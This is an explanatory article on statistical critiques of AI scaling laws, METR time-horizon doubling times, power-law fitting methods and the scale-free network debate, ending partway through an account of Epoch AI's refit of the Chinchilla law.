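# Statistical critiques of AI trend lines, scaling-law fits and doubling times

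## What a fitted trend line claims

A trend line is a curve fitted to measurements to show how one quantity changes with another. Many estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving rest on such lines. Some show how an AI system's accuracy changes with its size, and others show how the difficulty of the work the best systems can do changes over time. Researchers use them to decide how to spend computing budgets and to forecast when AI might do a month of skilled work unaided. Other researchers have re-examined the lines by refitting the same data, trying different curves or questioning the measurements.

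A language model, an AI system such as GPT-5, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is its average prediction error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how the loss falls as models grow. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computing power, meaning that it varied as a fixed power of that quantity. The fixed power is called the exponent. Researchers call such a fitted formula a scaling law. Another well-known example is the Chinchilla law of 2022, which combines model size and data in one equation.

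A trend line that plots capability over time needs a measure that stays usable as models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the testing organisation METR, proposes the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper estimates a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Across all the leading models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

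### Why the lines are straight

A power law for the loss L of a model with N parameters has the form L = a·N^(−α), where a and α are constants. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln L = ln a − α·ln N

which is the equation of a straight line if ln N runs along the horizontal axis and ln L up the vertical one. The exponent is the slope. For parameters Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.076, so doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, wherever the doubling starts. Small exponents make for slow gains. On that formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, and with their exponent of 0.050 for computing power it takes about a million times as much computing.

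Exponential growth needs a logarithm on the vertical axis only. If the horizon H grows with time t as H = H₀·e^(bt), then

ln H = ln H₀ + b·t

and the slope b is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time after which H has become 2H, so e^(bT) = 2 and therefore

T = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b.

A doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of 0.00335 per day, or growth by a factor of 3.4 in a year. Because the axis is logarithmic, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time.

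Under a pure power law, loss falls towards zero, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten before it gets there. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore includes an irreducible loss, a constant that no amount of size or data removes, and applies the power law only to the loss above it. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), several later studies did the same because it improved the fit. But the constant is also estimated from the data, and its value partly determines how straight the line is.

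Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 when the model doubles in size. Under a pure power law, each further doubling cuts the loss by 3.3%. Under a power law with an irreducible loss of 2.0, each doubling cuts the portion above 2.0 by 10%. After three doublings, the two curves predict losses of 2.71 and 2.73, a difference that ordinary measurement noise could hide. After twenty, they predict 1.52 and 2.12. Exponents can also differ between ranges of model size, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model".

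### Power-law functions and power-law distributions

The scaling laws above are power-law functions, which describe how one quantity depends on another and are fitted to pairs of values, such as a model's size and its loss. A power-law distribution describes how often values of each size occur in a single list. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) defines it as a distribution in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum. City populations may follow such a distribution. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this average is of little use because a large share of the population lives in cities hundreds of times bigger.

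Power-law distributions and scaling laws both plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes, and it is easy to misapply a criticism of one to the other. The heights in a plot of a distribution are frequencies, and each frequency in the tail is based on a handful of cases. Clauset and colleagues warn that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of such a histogram can produce a badly wrong exponent. That particular error does not apply to a scaling law, whose points are separate measurements of loss. A broader concern applies to both, because many curves that are not power laws look straight on logarithmic axes if the data cover a limited range.

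### Fitting a line and judging the fit

The most common way to fit a line is least squares, which chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. Kwa and colleagues used it to fit the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so a horizon of 4 seconds where the line predicts 2 seconds is as large a miss as 4 hours where it predicts 2 hours. Packard (2014), in a review of power laws in biology titled *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, points out that fitting a straight line to logarithms assumes that errors multiply the true value. If the errors are instead constant in size in the original units, the smallest measurements get too much weight.

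The main alternative to least squares is maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve's parameters to make the observed data as probable as possible. If a model passes 7 of 10 equally hard tasks, a success rate of 0.7 makes that result more probable than any other rate. The method suits yes-or-no outcomes, for which squared distances are awkward. When errors are normally distributed with a constant spread, it gives the same line as least squares.

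Neither method tests whether the curve has the right shape. Clauset and colleagues stress that maximum likelihood finds the best power law even for data that follow no power law, without indicating that the shape is wrong. A close fit is also weak evidence that the shape is right. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2019) generated twenty points from a parabola plus random noise and fitted ten polynomials to them, from a flat line up to degree nine. The error on the twenty points fell as the degree rose, because a more flexible curve can always match the data at least as well. On twenty thousand new points from the same source, the curves more complicated than a parabola did much worse because they had fitted the noise in the original points.

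Cross-validation gives a similar check without new data. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the curve to four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. For a trend line, withholding random points mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps between neighbouring points. To test forecasting, the analyst has to withhold the newest or largest models and predict them from the rest.

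A confidence interval expresses how uncertain an estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. Shalizi (2024) adds in *The Bootstrap* that either the true value lies in the interval, or something very unlikely has happened, or, as people tend to forget, the specification is wrong.

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, obtains such intervals by creating many artificial datasets, repeating the estimate on each, and measuring how widely the results scatter. The artificial data can come from a simulation of the fitted curve or from resampling, which draws from the original observations with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture *Bootstrap* (2020) describes both versions. Kwa and colleagues resampled families of tasks,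 then tasks, then single attempts, 10,000 times, and got an interval of 166 to 240 days around their estimate of 207 days. The interval reflects chance variation in the tasks and attempts sampled, but it doesn't account for the possibility that growth is not exponential, or that the tasks differ from real work in ways that matter.

### From description to forecast

Shalizi observes that someone who reports the slope with the smallest squared error makes a claim only about the data in hand and assumes only that the arithmetic is correct. The statement that horizons on these tasks doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025 is close to such a summary. Saying that they will keep doubling every 207 days is an extrapolation, which assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues noted that slower growth in computing power could hold the trend back,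 while the automation of AI research could speed it up. They attributed most of the uncertainty in their forecast to such changes and to the gap between their tasks and real work, neither of which their error bars include.

The forecast wait for a longer time horizon is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. For example, a model might have a horizon of 4 hours, which lies between the 214 minutes for GPT-5 and the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). To reach a working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, its horizon must grow by a factor of 167/4, or about 42. That takes about 5.4 doublings, since 2 to the power 5.4 is about 42.

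| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in a year | From 4 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Kwa and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 2.9-fold | 3.5 years |
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, central estimate | 3.4-fold | 3.1 years |
| 166 days | Kwa and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 4.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 on a revised set of tasks | 17-fold | 1.3 years |

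The projected date shifts by about a year between the ends of the published interval around the 207-day doubling time. Fitting a different set of models and tasks gives a doubling time of 89 days, which brings the date forward by about 1.7 years.

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect. If the true horizon is 2 hours instead of 4, the month-long task arrives one doubling later, which is seven months at the slower rate and three at the faster. Starting from a newer model also shortens the wait only modestly. The software blog emptysqua.re reports a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is still 3.8 doublings short of a working month. The definition of a month has a larger effect. Using a calendar month of 720 hours would add about 2.1 doublings, or 1.2 years at the 207-day rate. Kwa and colleagues chose working hours because people cannot work around the clock.

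Forecasters use the line this way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and calculated that the 2019–2025 rate, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She already thought the software engineering forecasts she had published a month earlier were much too conservative.

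### What a critic needs to know

Some objections to a trend line require only the published numbers. Anyone with a list of horizons and release dates can recompute the doubling time, drop a few points to see whether it changes, or fit a different curve. A reader who knows statistics but has never trained a model can also notice that an interval looks too narrow for the amount of data.

Other objections concern how the researchers took their measurements. On emptysqua.re, a reader at the software company MongoDB pointed out that the human times in the METR paper come only from people who persisted and succeeded within an eight-hour limit, whereas the models had no time limit and were scored on how often they succeeded. METR disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its 2026 set and had estimated the other 26. Refitting the trend line would not reveal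 either fact. If the human times are too short by the same factor for every task, the doubling time doesn't change, but it does if that factor grows with task length.

To assess a scaling law, a critic may also need to know how training works. Comparing a small model with a large one is fair only if the experimenters trained each with suitable settings. Otherwise the exponent partly reflects the settings, and a table of sizes and losses won't show this. For each disputed line, readers can therefore ask whether the critic needed only the published numbers or also had to know how researchers made the measurements or how they train models.

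## Power-law claims in physics and network science

Scientists argued over straight lines on logarithmic axes long before language models existed. The economist Vilfredo Pareto fitted such lines to wealth data at the end of the nineteenth century. According to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018), power laws became central to the physics of phase transitions in the 1960s and 1970s, in work that won Kenneth Wilson the 1982 Nobel Prize, and later to the study of fractals. By 2007 researchers had reported power-law distributions in the populations of cities, the severity of wars, the sizes of forest fires and the links between websites, and most of them had judged the fit by eye.

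These claims all concern power-law distributions, not scaling laws, but researchers who re-examined them worked out how to test a power law properly. Critics of that work identified when such a test is unfair.

### Why a straight-looking plot is weak evidence

The most troublesome rival to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the normal bell curve. The logarithm of its probability density is

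ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)² / 2σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. On logarithmic axes this is a parabola, with slope −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². If μ is 0.3 and σ is 2, the slope is −1.6 at x = 15 and −2.2 at x = 150. A bend that gentle is easy to miss, especially in the tail, where there are few observations. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from this lognormal, from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and from an exponential distribution, all starting at 15. All three samples looked roughly straight.

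Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, listed the usual mistakes in a 2007 blog post, *So You Think You Have a Power Law*. He noted that "lots of distributions give you straight-ish lines on a log-log plot." Fitting the line by least squares gives a poor estimate of the exponent, and the fitted line is generally not a probability distribution, because its probabilities do not add up to one. The error bars from regression software are also wrong, because the formulas assume a kind of noise that samples from a power law do not have. A high R², the fraction of the variance that the line accounts for, does not help establish a power law, because other distributions also produce high values. Researchers usually decided by eye where the tail began, and they seldom tried other distributions on the same data.

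Shalizi also told researchers to ask whether they cared about the exact form of the distribution. Often all that matters is that it is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. The exact form does matter to researchers who want to say how common enormous events are, or whose theory predicts a particular tail. In *Power laws and all that jazz*, Clauset (2007) drew a related distinction between summarizing data and explaining them. A power law may be a convenient summary, but theorists who fit one usually want an explanation, which requires them to rule out the alternatives.

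### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

The procedure starts with the exponent. Suppose that the power law holds above some minimum, x_min, and that n observations lie at or above it. The probability density there is

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α)

and the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability of all n observations together, is

ln L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

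The maximum lies where the derivative with respect to α is zero, so n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(x_i/x_min) and

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

For the five values 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40, with x_min = 10, the ratios to the minimum are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4. The logarithms of these ratios are 0, 0.182, 0.405, 0.693 and 1.386, which add up to 2.667. The estimated exponent is 1 + 5/2.667, or 2.87. Its standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, here 0.84, so an estimate from five values is very imprecise. If the largest value were 400 instead of 40, the estimate would fall to 2.01. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least about 50 observations. For whole-number data, such as counts of links, the exact equation has no simple solution, but replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula works well once x_min is about 6 or more.

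The estimate depends on where the tail begins. Raising x_min from 10 to 12, which drops the value 10, increases the exponent in the example from 2.87 to 3.06. Setting x_min too low includes data that follow no power law and can bias the exponent badly, while setting it too high discards good data. To choose x_min, the procedure fits a power law above each candidate minimum and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of the data above a given value and the share that the fitted curve predicts. With x_min = 10, the largest gap is 0.2 and occurs just above 10, where the curve predicts that nearly all the values are larger but only four of the five are. With x_min = 12, the corresponding gap is one value in four, or 0.25, so the procedure keeps 10. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably found the right starting point when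 about 1,000 observations lay in the tail.

The analyst then tests whether a power law suits the data by generating many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, filling in the part below x_min by resampling the real data. The analyst fits a power law to each artificial dataset, estimating x_min again, and calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the dataset and its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets whose distance is larger than that of the real data. Refitting each one matters because the real data were also compared with their own best fit. About 2,500 artificial datasets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

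A high p-value does not prove that data follow a power law. With around 100 observations, the lognormal and exponential samples usually passed the test too, and the test ruled them out only when the samples were larger. The analyst therefore also fits rival distributions to the same tail and compares their likelihoods. The test statistic is the log-likelihood of the power law minus that of the rival, so a positive value means the power law fits better. For the five values above, the best power law has a log-likelihood of −16.04 and the best exponential −16.20. The difference of 0.17 means that the data are about 1.2 times as probable under the power law, which is far too little to choose between them. In 1989 the economist Quang Vuong published a method for estimating how much the difference would vary by chance, which lets the analyst also conclude that there is too little evidence to prefer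 either distribution.

A power law with an exponential cut-off, x^(−α)·e^(−λx), needs special treatment as a rival. It bends downwards at very large values and becomes a pure power law when λ is zero, so it always fits at least as well. The analyst therefore has to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce.

### Least squares on data with a known exponent

Clauset and colleagues measured how badly the older methods did by generating 10,000 whole numbers and 10,000 continuous values from power laws with an exponent of 2.5, then estimating the exponent in six ways.

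| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, histogram with equal bins | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Least squares, histogram with widening bins | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Least squares, cumulative plot with equal bins | 2.37 | 2.48 |
| Least squares, cumulative plot without bins | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 4.46 | 2.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 2.49 | 2.19 |

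The histogram fits missed the exponent by 1 or more, which is enough to change the practical meaning of the result. With an exponent of 2.5, one value in 1,000 is more than 100 times the minimum, while with an exponent of 1.39 about one in six is. The software's reported error on the 1.39 estimate was only 0.05, so it didn't reveal the problem. Cumulative plots, which show the share of values above each point, gave much better estimates because they fluctuate less. Their error bars were still far too small, because regression formulas assume the points are independent, and neighbouring points on a cumulative plot share nearly all their data.

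Maximum likelihood can also give poor estimates. The continuous formula gave 4.46, the worst estimate in the table, when applied to whole numbers that start at 1.

The new procedure also gave exponents that differed from published ones. Earlier researchers had put the exponent for citations of scientific papers at 2.5 or 2.9, while the new procedure gave 3.16 ± 0.06.

### Twenty-four real datasets

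Clauset and colleagues then applied the procedure to twenty-four datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed. After comparing the power law with rival distributions, they judged the support for a pure power law to be good in one case, moderate in ten and absent in three. In the other ten they preferred a power law with a cut-off.

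| Quantity | Values in the tail | p-value | Support for a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 0.49 | Good |
| Populations of US cities | 580 | 0.76 | Moderate |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 0.68 | Moderate |
| Deaths in wars, relative to population | 70 | 0.20 | Moderate |
| Intensity of solar flares | 1,711 | 1.00 | With cut-off |
| Intensity of Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | 0.00 | With cut-off |
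| Links to websites | 28,986 | 0.00 | With cut-off |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 302 | 0.00 | None |

"Moderate" means that the power law fits but so does at least one rival. That rival was usually the lognormal, which the tests ruled out for only one dataset, the sizes of files downloaded from the web. The two curves are so close over realistic ranges that separating them would take an enormous sample. The power law failed the test for wealth, the subject Pareto studied, although none of the rivals fitted any better.

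The solar flares show why both tests are needed. The power law has a perfect p-value for these data, yet adding a cut-off clearly improves the fit. This can happen because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is not very sensitive at the extreme end of the tail, where a cut-off has its effect.

Some of the passes are weak evidence. The religions dataset, which counts the followers of religious denominations, passed with only 39 values in its tail, and the wars dataset with 70. Samples this small would rarely reveal a departure from a power law. Very large samples have the opposite problem, because the test can reject a power law over a deviation too small to matter for the question being studied. This became the main objection when Aaron Clauset applied the procedure to networks.

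### Are real networks scale-free?

A network consists of nodes and the links between them, and a node's degree is its number of links. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the degrees in three real networks followed power laws. They attributed this to preferential attachment, a growth process in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. They called such networks scale-free because, under a power law, the ratio of nodes with 200 links to nodes with 300 links is the same as the ratio of nodes with 2,000 links to nodes with 3,000 links. Many other researchers then reported scale-free networks in biology, technology and society.

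If a network's degree distribution follows a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, the average degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the variance increases without limit. In theory, an infinite network of this kind has no epidemic threshold, so even a weakly contagious disease can reach a large part of it.

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested how common scale-free networks are, using 928 datasets from an online index of research networks. About half were biological, and most of the rest were social or technological. Many networks have more than one list of degrees. A directed network, for example, has separate lists for incoming links, outgoing links and both combined. Broido and Clauset therefore converted every dataset into simple graphs with one list each, discarded graphs too sparse or too dense to be scale-free, and ran the 2007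 procedure on the remaining 3,662. They then classified the datasets by how strong the evidence was that they were scale-free.

| Class | Requirement | Share of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the test of fit in at least half the graphs | 29% |
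| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of graphs, and no rival better in at least 95% | 4% |

The classes overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. When Broido and Clauset compared the power law directly with the lognormal, the lognormal fit better in 48% of datasets and the power law in 12%, with neither clearly better in the rest. The results varied by field, with 28% of technological networks but no social networks in the Strong class.

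Broido and Clauset also checked how much these numbers depended on their choices. Fungal and slime-mould growth networks made up 28% of the collection, and all of them failed. Without them, the Strongest share rises only to 5%, though the Weakest share rises to 40%. Counting a dataset if any of its graphs qualifies raises the Strongest share to 18%. They also examined how the spread of degrees changes with network size, which doesn't require fitting a distribution. If most networks had exponents between 2 and 3, larger networks should have a much larger spread relative to the average. They found little sign of this.

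### What the defenders replied

Barabási responded in *Love is All You Need* (2018) to the preprint that Broido and Clauset (2018) had released a year before publication. He argued that nobody who knew the theory expected a pure power law. Preferential attachment produces one only in an idealized network with no other processes at work. In real networks, old nodes form links with each other, nodes disappear, and some nodes attract links better than others. Each of these processes changes the distribution in a predictable way. Links between existing nodes, for instance, lead to

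P(k) = C(k + A)^(−γ)

where P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k, γ is the exponent and A and C are constants. Suppose that γ is 3 and A is 5. Between degrees 5 and 10 the curve falls as if its exponent were 1.75. Between 50 and 100 the apparent exponent is 2.80, and between 500 and 1,000 it is 2.98. The power law appears only in the far tail, and no value of k exists above which it is exact. Other processes produce a cut-off at high degrees. Barabási pointed out that about half of the networks in the preprint favoured a power law with a cut-off, which he took as support for the theory.

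Barabási's technical objections concerned the conversion into simple graphs. In a citation network, the number of citations a paper receives has a heavy tail, but the number of references it contains depends on journal policy. If only the incoming links follow a power law, one in three of the resulting graphs passes, and the network fails a rule that requires half to pass. Barabási also found, in the preprint's appendix, that artificial networks grown by preferential attachment never reached the Strongest class, and that 38% of them missed even the Weakest. Of the purely random networks, which are not scale-free, 51% reached the Weakest class.

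The objection to the conversion is sound for the Strongest class, since a network grown by a known scale-free process should be able to reach it. In the published version, Broido and Clauset noted that such networks do reach it under the permissive rule, which gives the 18% figure. They also reported a similar overall pattern when they used only networks that needed no conversion. If half of the random networks pass as Weakest, then the 29% of real datasets in that class probably overstates how many follow a power law, which on balance weakens Barabási's case.

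His point about cut-offs is harder to dismiss. Broido and Clauset got similar results after removing the power law with a cut-off from their list of alternative distributions. But their test of fit still compares the data with a pure power law, so a network that follows the theory's prediction, including the cut-off, can fail the test.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, turned the point about the far tail into a definition. They counted a distribution as a power law if the share of nodes with degree above k has the form

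ℓ(k)·k^(−(γ−1))

where ℓ is a slowly varying function, meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 as k grows, for any fixed t. A logarithm qualifies, for example. The function can take any shape at all below some very high degree. Expecting a pure power law from real data, they argued, is like expecting objects on Earth to move as though there were no friction.

They estimated the exponent γ in three ways that are guaranteed to converge on the right value under this definition. One of them, the Hill estimator, uses the same formula as the worked example above but a different rule for choosing where the tail starts. They called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5, and applied this test to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes. 49% of the undirected networks qualified. Among the directed ones, 82% had a power law in either their incoming or their outgoing links, and 24% had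 one in both.

The figures of 49% and 4% measure different properties, so they do not contradict each other. Voitalov and colleagues accepted exponents of up to 5, a limit they called arbitrary, while Broido and Clauset's two strictest classes require an exponent between 2 and 3. The two groups also disagreed about the 2007 procedure. Clauset and colleagues had reported that it seemed to recover the right exponent for curves such as C(x + A)^(−α) if the sample was large enough. Voitalov and colleagues found that the procedure often did much worse than their estimators when ℓ was not constant, including on networks grown by preferential attachment.

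Voitalov and colleagues acknowledged that no hypothesis test can check whether a network meets the broader definition. For a sample of any size, some distributions that meet it look nothing like a power law, and some that fail it look like one. Measuring a network therefore cannot refute the claim that it is scale-free in this sense. One can also infer little from the claim about the network as it is now, because many properties of a finite network depend on ℓ.

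Other researchers looked for evidence about growth instead of a better fit. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller samples of their own nodes, using methods from the physics of critical phenomena. Many networks changed with size as expected of scale-free networks. The paper also warns that standard maximum-likelihood methods can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated, because they assume independent observations. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) adds that nobody knows how much data the 2007 procedure needs to reach a given accuracy on networks.

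### What both sides accept

In a blog post, *Steak-pun networks*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2018) wrote that one camp sees scale-freeness as an emergent property and the other as a statistical one. Holme (2019) explained why they talked past each other in *Rare and everywhere*, a commentary published alongside the study. For the first camp, a network is scale-free if its degrees would approach a power law as it kept growing by the same process, so a finite network could fail a test today and pass later, or the reverse. The second camp judges a network by the data that exist. Holme thought both ideas were useful and that researchers should give them different names. He also noted that the first is strictly untestable for a network whose growth nobody recorded.

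Researchers disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Broido and Clauset, Barabási, and Voitalov and colleagues all hold that pure power laws are uncommon in real networks. Nobody defends drawing a line through a histogram and reading off the slope. Holme believed that most of his colleagues already considered whether a distribution is heavy-tailed far more important than whether it is a power law. Broido and Clauset accepted that scale-free networks can be useful in some calculations even when real degrees are only heavy-tailed. Barabási said that the unusual behaviour of these networks comes from their high variance and does not require a pure power law.

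The critics used only statistics and a large collection of data to show that the usual evidence for power laws was poor, but Barabási had to know how networks grow to say which curve they should have tested instead.

### What applies to AI scaling laws

The points in a scaling-law fit are separate measurements, so the best-known part of this critique, the objection to fitting histograms, does not apply. The curve also does not have to add up to one like a set of probabilities. The formula 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min) estimates how often values of each size occur, so it would make no sense here. Clauset and colleagues themselves say that the usual error formula for a regression slope is correct when the noise in each measurement is independent and normally distributed. Losses from separately trained models may come close to that, but several readings from a single training run would not, because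 they depend on one another, much as neighbouring points on a cumulative plot do.

The demand to compare a power law with rival curves does apply to scaling-law fits. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model was about two million times the size of their smallest, yet by their formula the loss falls only to about a third of its starting value over that range. The line is so shallow that a slight bend would be hard to see. Clauset and colleagues warned that distributions which look identical within the data can differ enormously far out in the tail, and power laws with and without an irreducible loss diverge in the same way. The difference matters for forecasting the loss of a model a thousand times larger than those measured, though not for choosing a model size within the measured range.

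Scaling laws also need a test of fit. An analyst can adapt the synthetic-dataset test by simulating losses from the fitted curve, adding realistic noise, refitting the curve to each simulation and checking whether the real points miss by more than the simulated ones do. Estimating realistic noise requires training the same model more than once. Looking for a pattern in the misses takes less compute. If the smallest and largest models all lie above the curve and the middle ones below it, the curve has the wrong shape, however high its R². Clauset and colleagues allow cross-validation in place of the likelihood ratio for comparing rival fits.

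Finally, anyone who fits a scaling law should state the range over which it holds and how they chose it. Dropping the smallest models because they do not follow the trend may be justified, but it can change the exponent, just as moving x_min from 10 to 12 did in the worked example. A pure power law for loss also cannot be defended, as scale-free networks could be, by saying that it holds in the far tail beyond the messy data, because the real loss curve must flatten at some point. Forecasters usually care about the next factor of ten or a hundred, where any correction to the power law still matters. The same three demands apply to METR's time horizons, for which the main alternatives to exponential growth are faster-than-exponential growth and a curve that levels off.

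## Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, refitted the law and found that the published values of its constants were wrong. Their corrected version agrees better with the rest of the DeepMind paper, so it did not overturn the paper's main advice.

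Before 2022, developers used most of each increase in computing power to make models larger. The earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so a tenfold increase in compute should multiply each by about 3.2.

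To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed less computing power to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. The two models differed in a few other details of training, and DeepMind had no other pair of large models to compare. The result is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but it provides little information about the exact ratio of parameters to tokens to aim for.

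Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter nevertheless became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on much more data because it costs less to run.

### How the law gives a best model size

The law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink.

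Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameters. The total number of operations C, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is therefore about 6ND. On a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives

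L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying it by N leaves the condition

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

which means that a slightly larger model would gain as much from its size as it would lose from its smaller share of data. Solving for N gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The budget then fixes the best number of tokens at (C/6)^(1−a)/G. If α and β are equal, a is one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. If β is smaller than α, the data term falls more slowly, so data has to grow faster than model size. The exponent a sets only the rate of growth, so the ratio at any particular budget also depends on G, and therefore on A and B.

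### Three estimates of one exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, which they called Approaches 1, 2 and 3. In Approach 1, they trained models of several fixed sizes for four different lengths each and recorded the loss throughout. They then found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets and fitted a power law relating model size to budget, which gave a = 0.50.

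The parabola method uses nine fixed compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP. For each budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes and fitted a parabola to final loss against the logarithm of model size. They took the lowest point of each parabola as the best size for that budget, then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes, which gave an exponent of a = 0.49.

The direct fit estimates all five parameters of the law at once from the final losses. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few outlying runs cannot dominate the fit. This gave a = 0.46.

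Small differences between the three exponents grow in extrapolation. For a model with a trillion parameters, the recommended amount of training data is 21 trillion tokens under the training-curve method, 27 trillion under the parabola method and 94 trillion under the direct fit. For Gopher's compute budget, the recommended model size is 40 billion parameters under the direct fit and 67 billion under the training-curve method. DeepMind chose a size for Chinchilla near the upper end of that range.

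The low result came mainly from a fault in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a different, plausible explanation. The relation between compute budget and best model size seemed to bend slightly downwards at large budgets, and larger runs had more influence on the fit because the Huber loss treated many small runs as outliers.

### Recovering the data from a figure

DeepMind had not released its table of runs, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed a large part of it from a figure in DeepMind's paper. Each run is a dot in the figure, with its position showing the training budget and model size and its colour showing the loss. The figure was stored as a vector drawing, which lists the coordinates and colour of every shape, so they could read exact positions from the file. They worked out the scale of each axis from its labels and ticks.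 To recover the losses, they matched each dot's colour to the 256 shades of the colour bar, which limited the precision to about 0.01.

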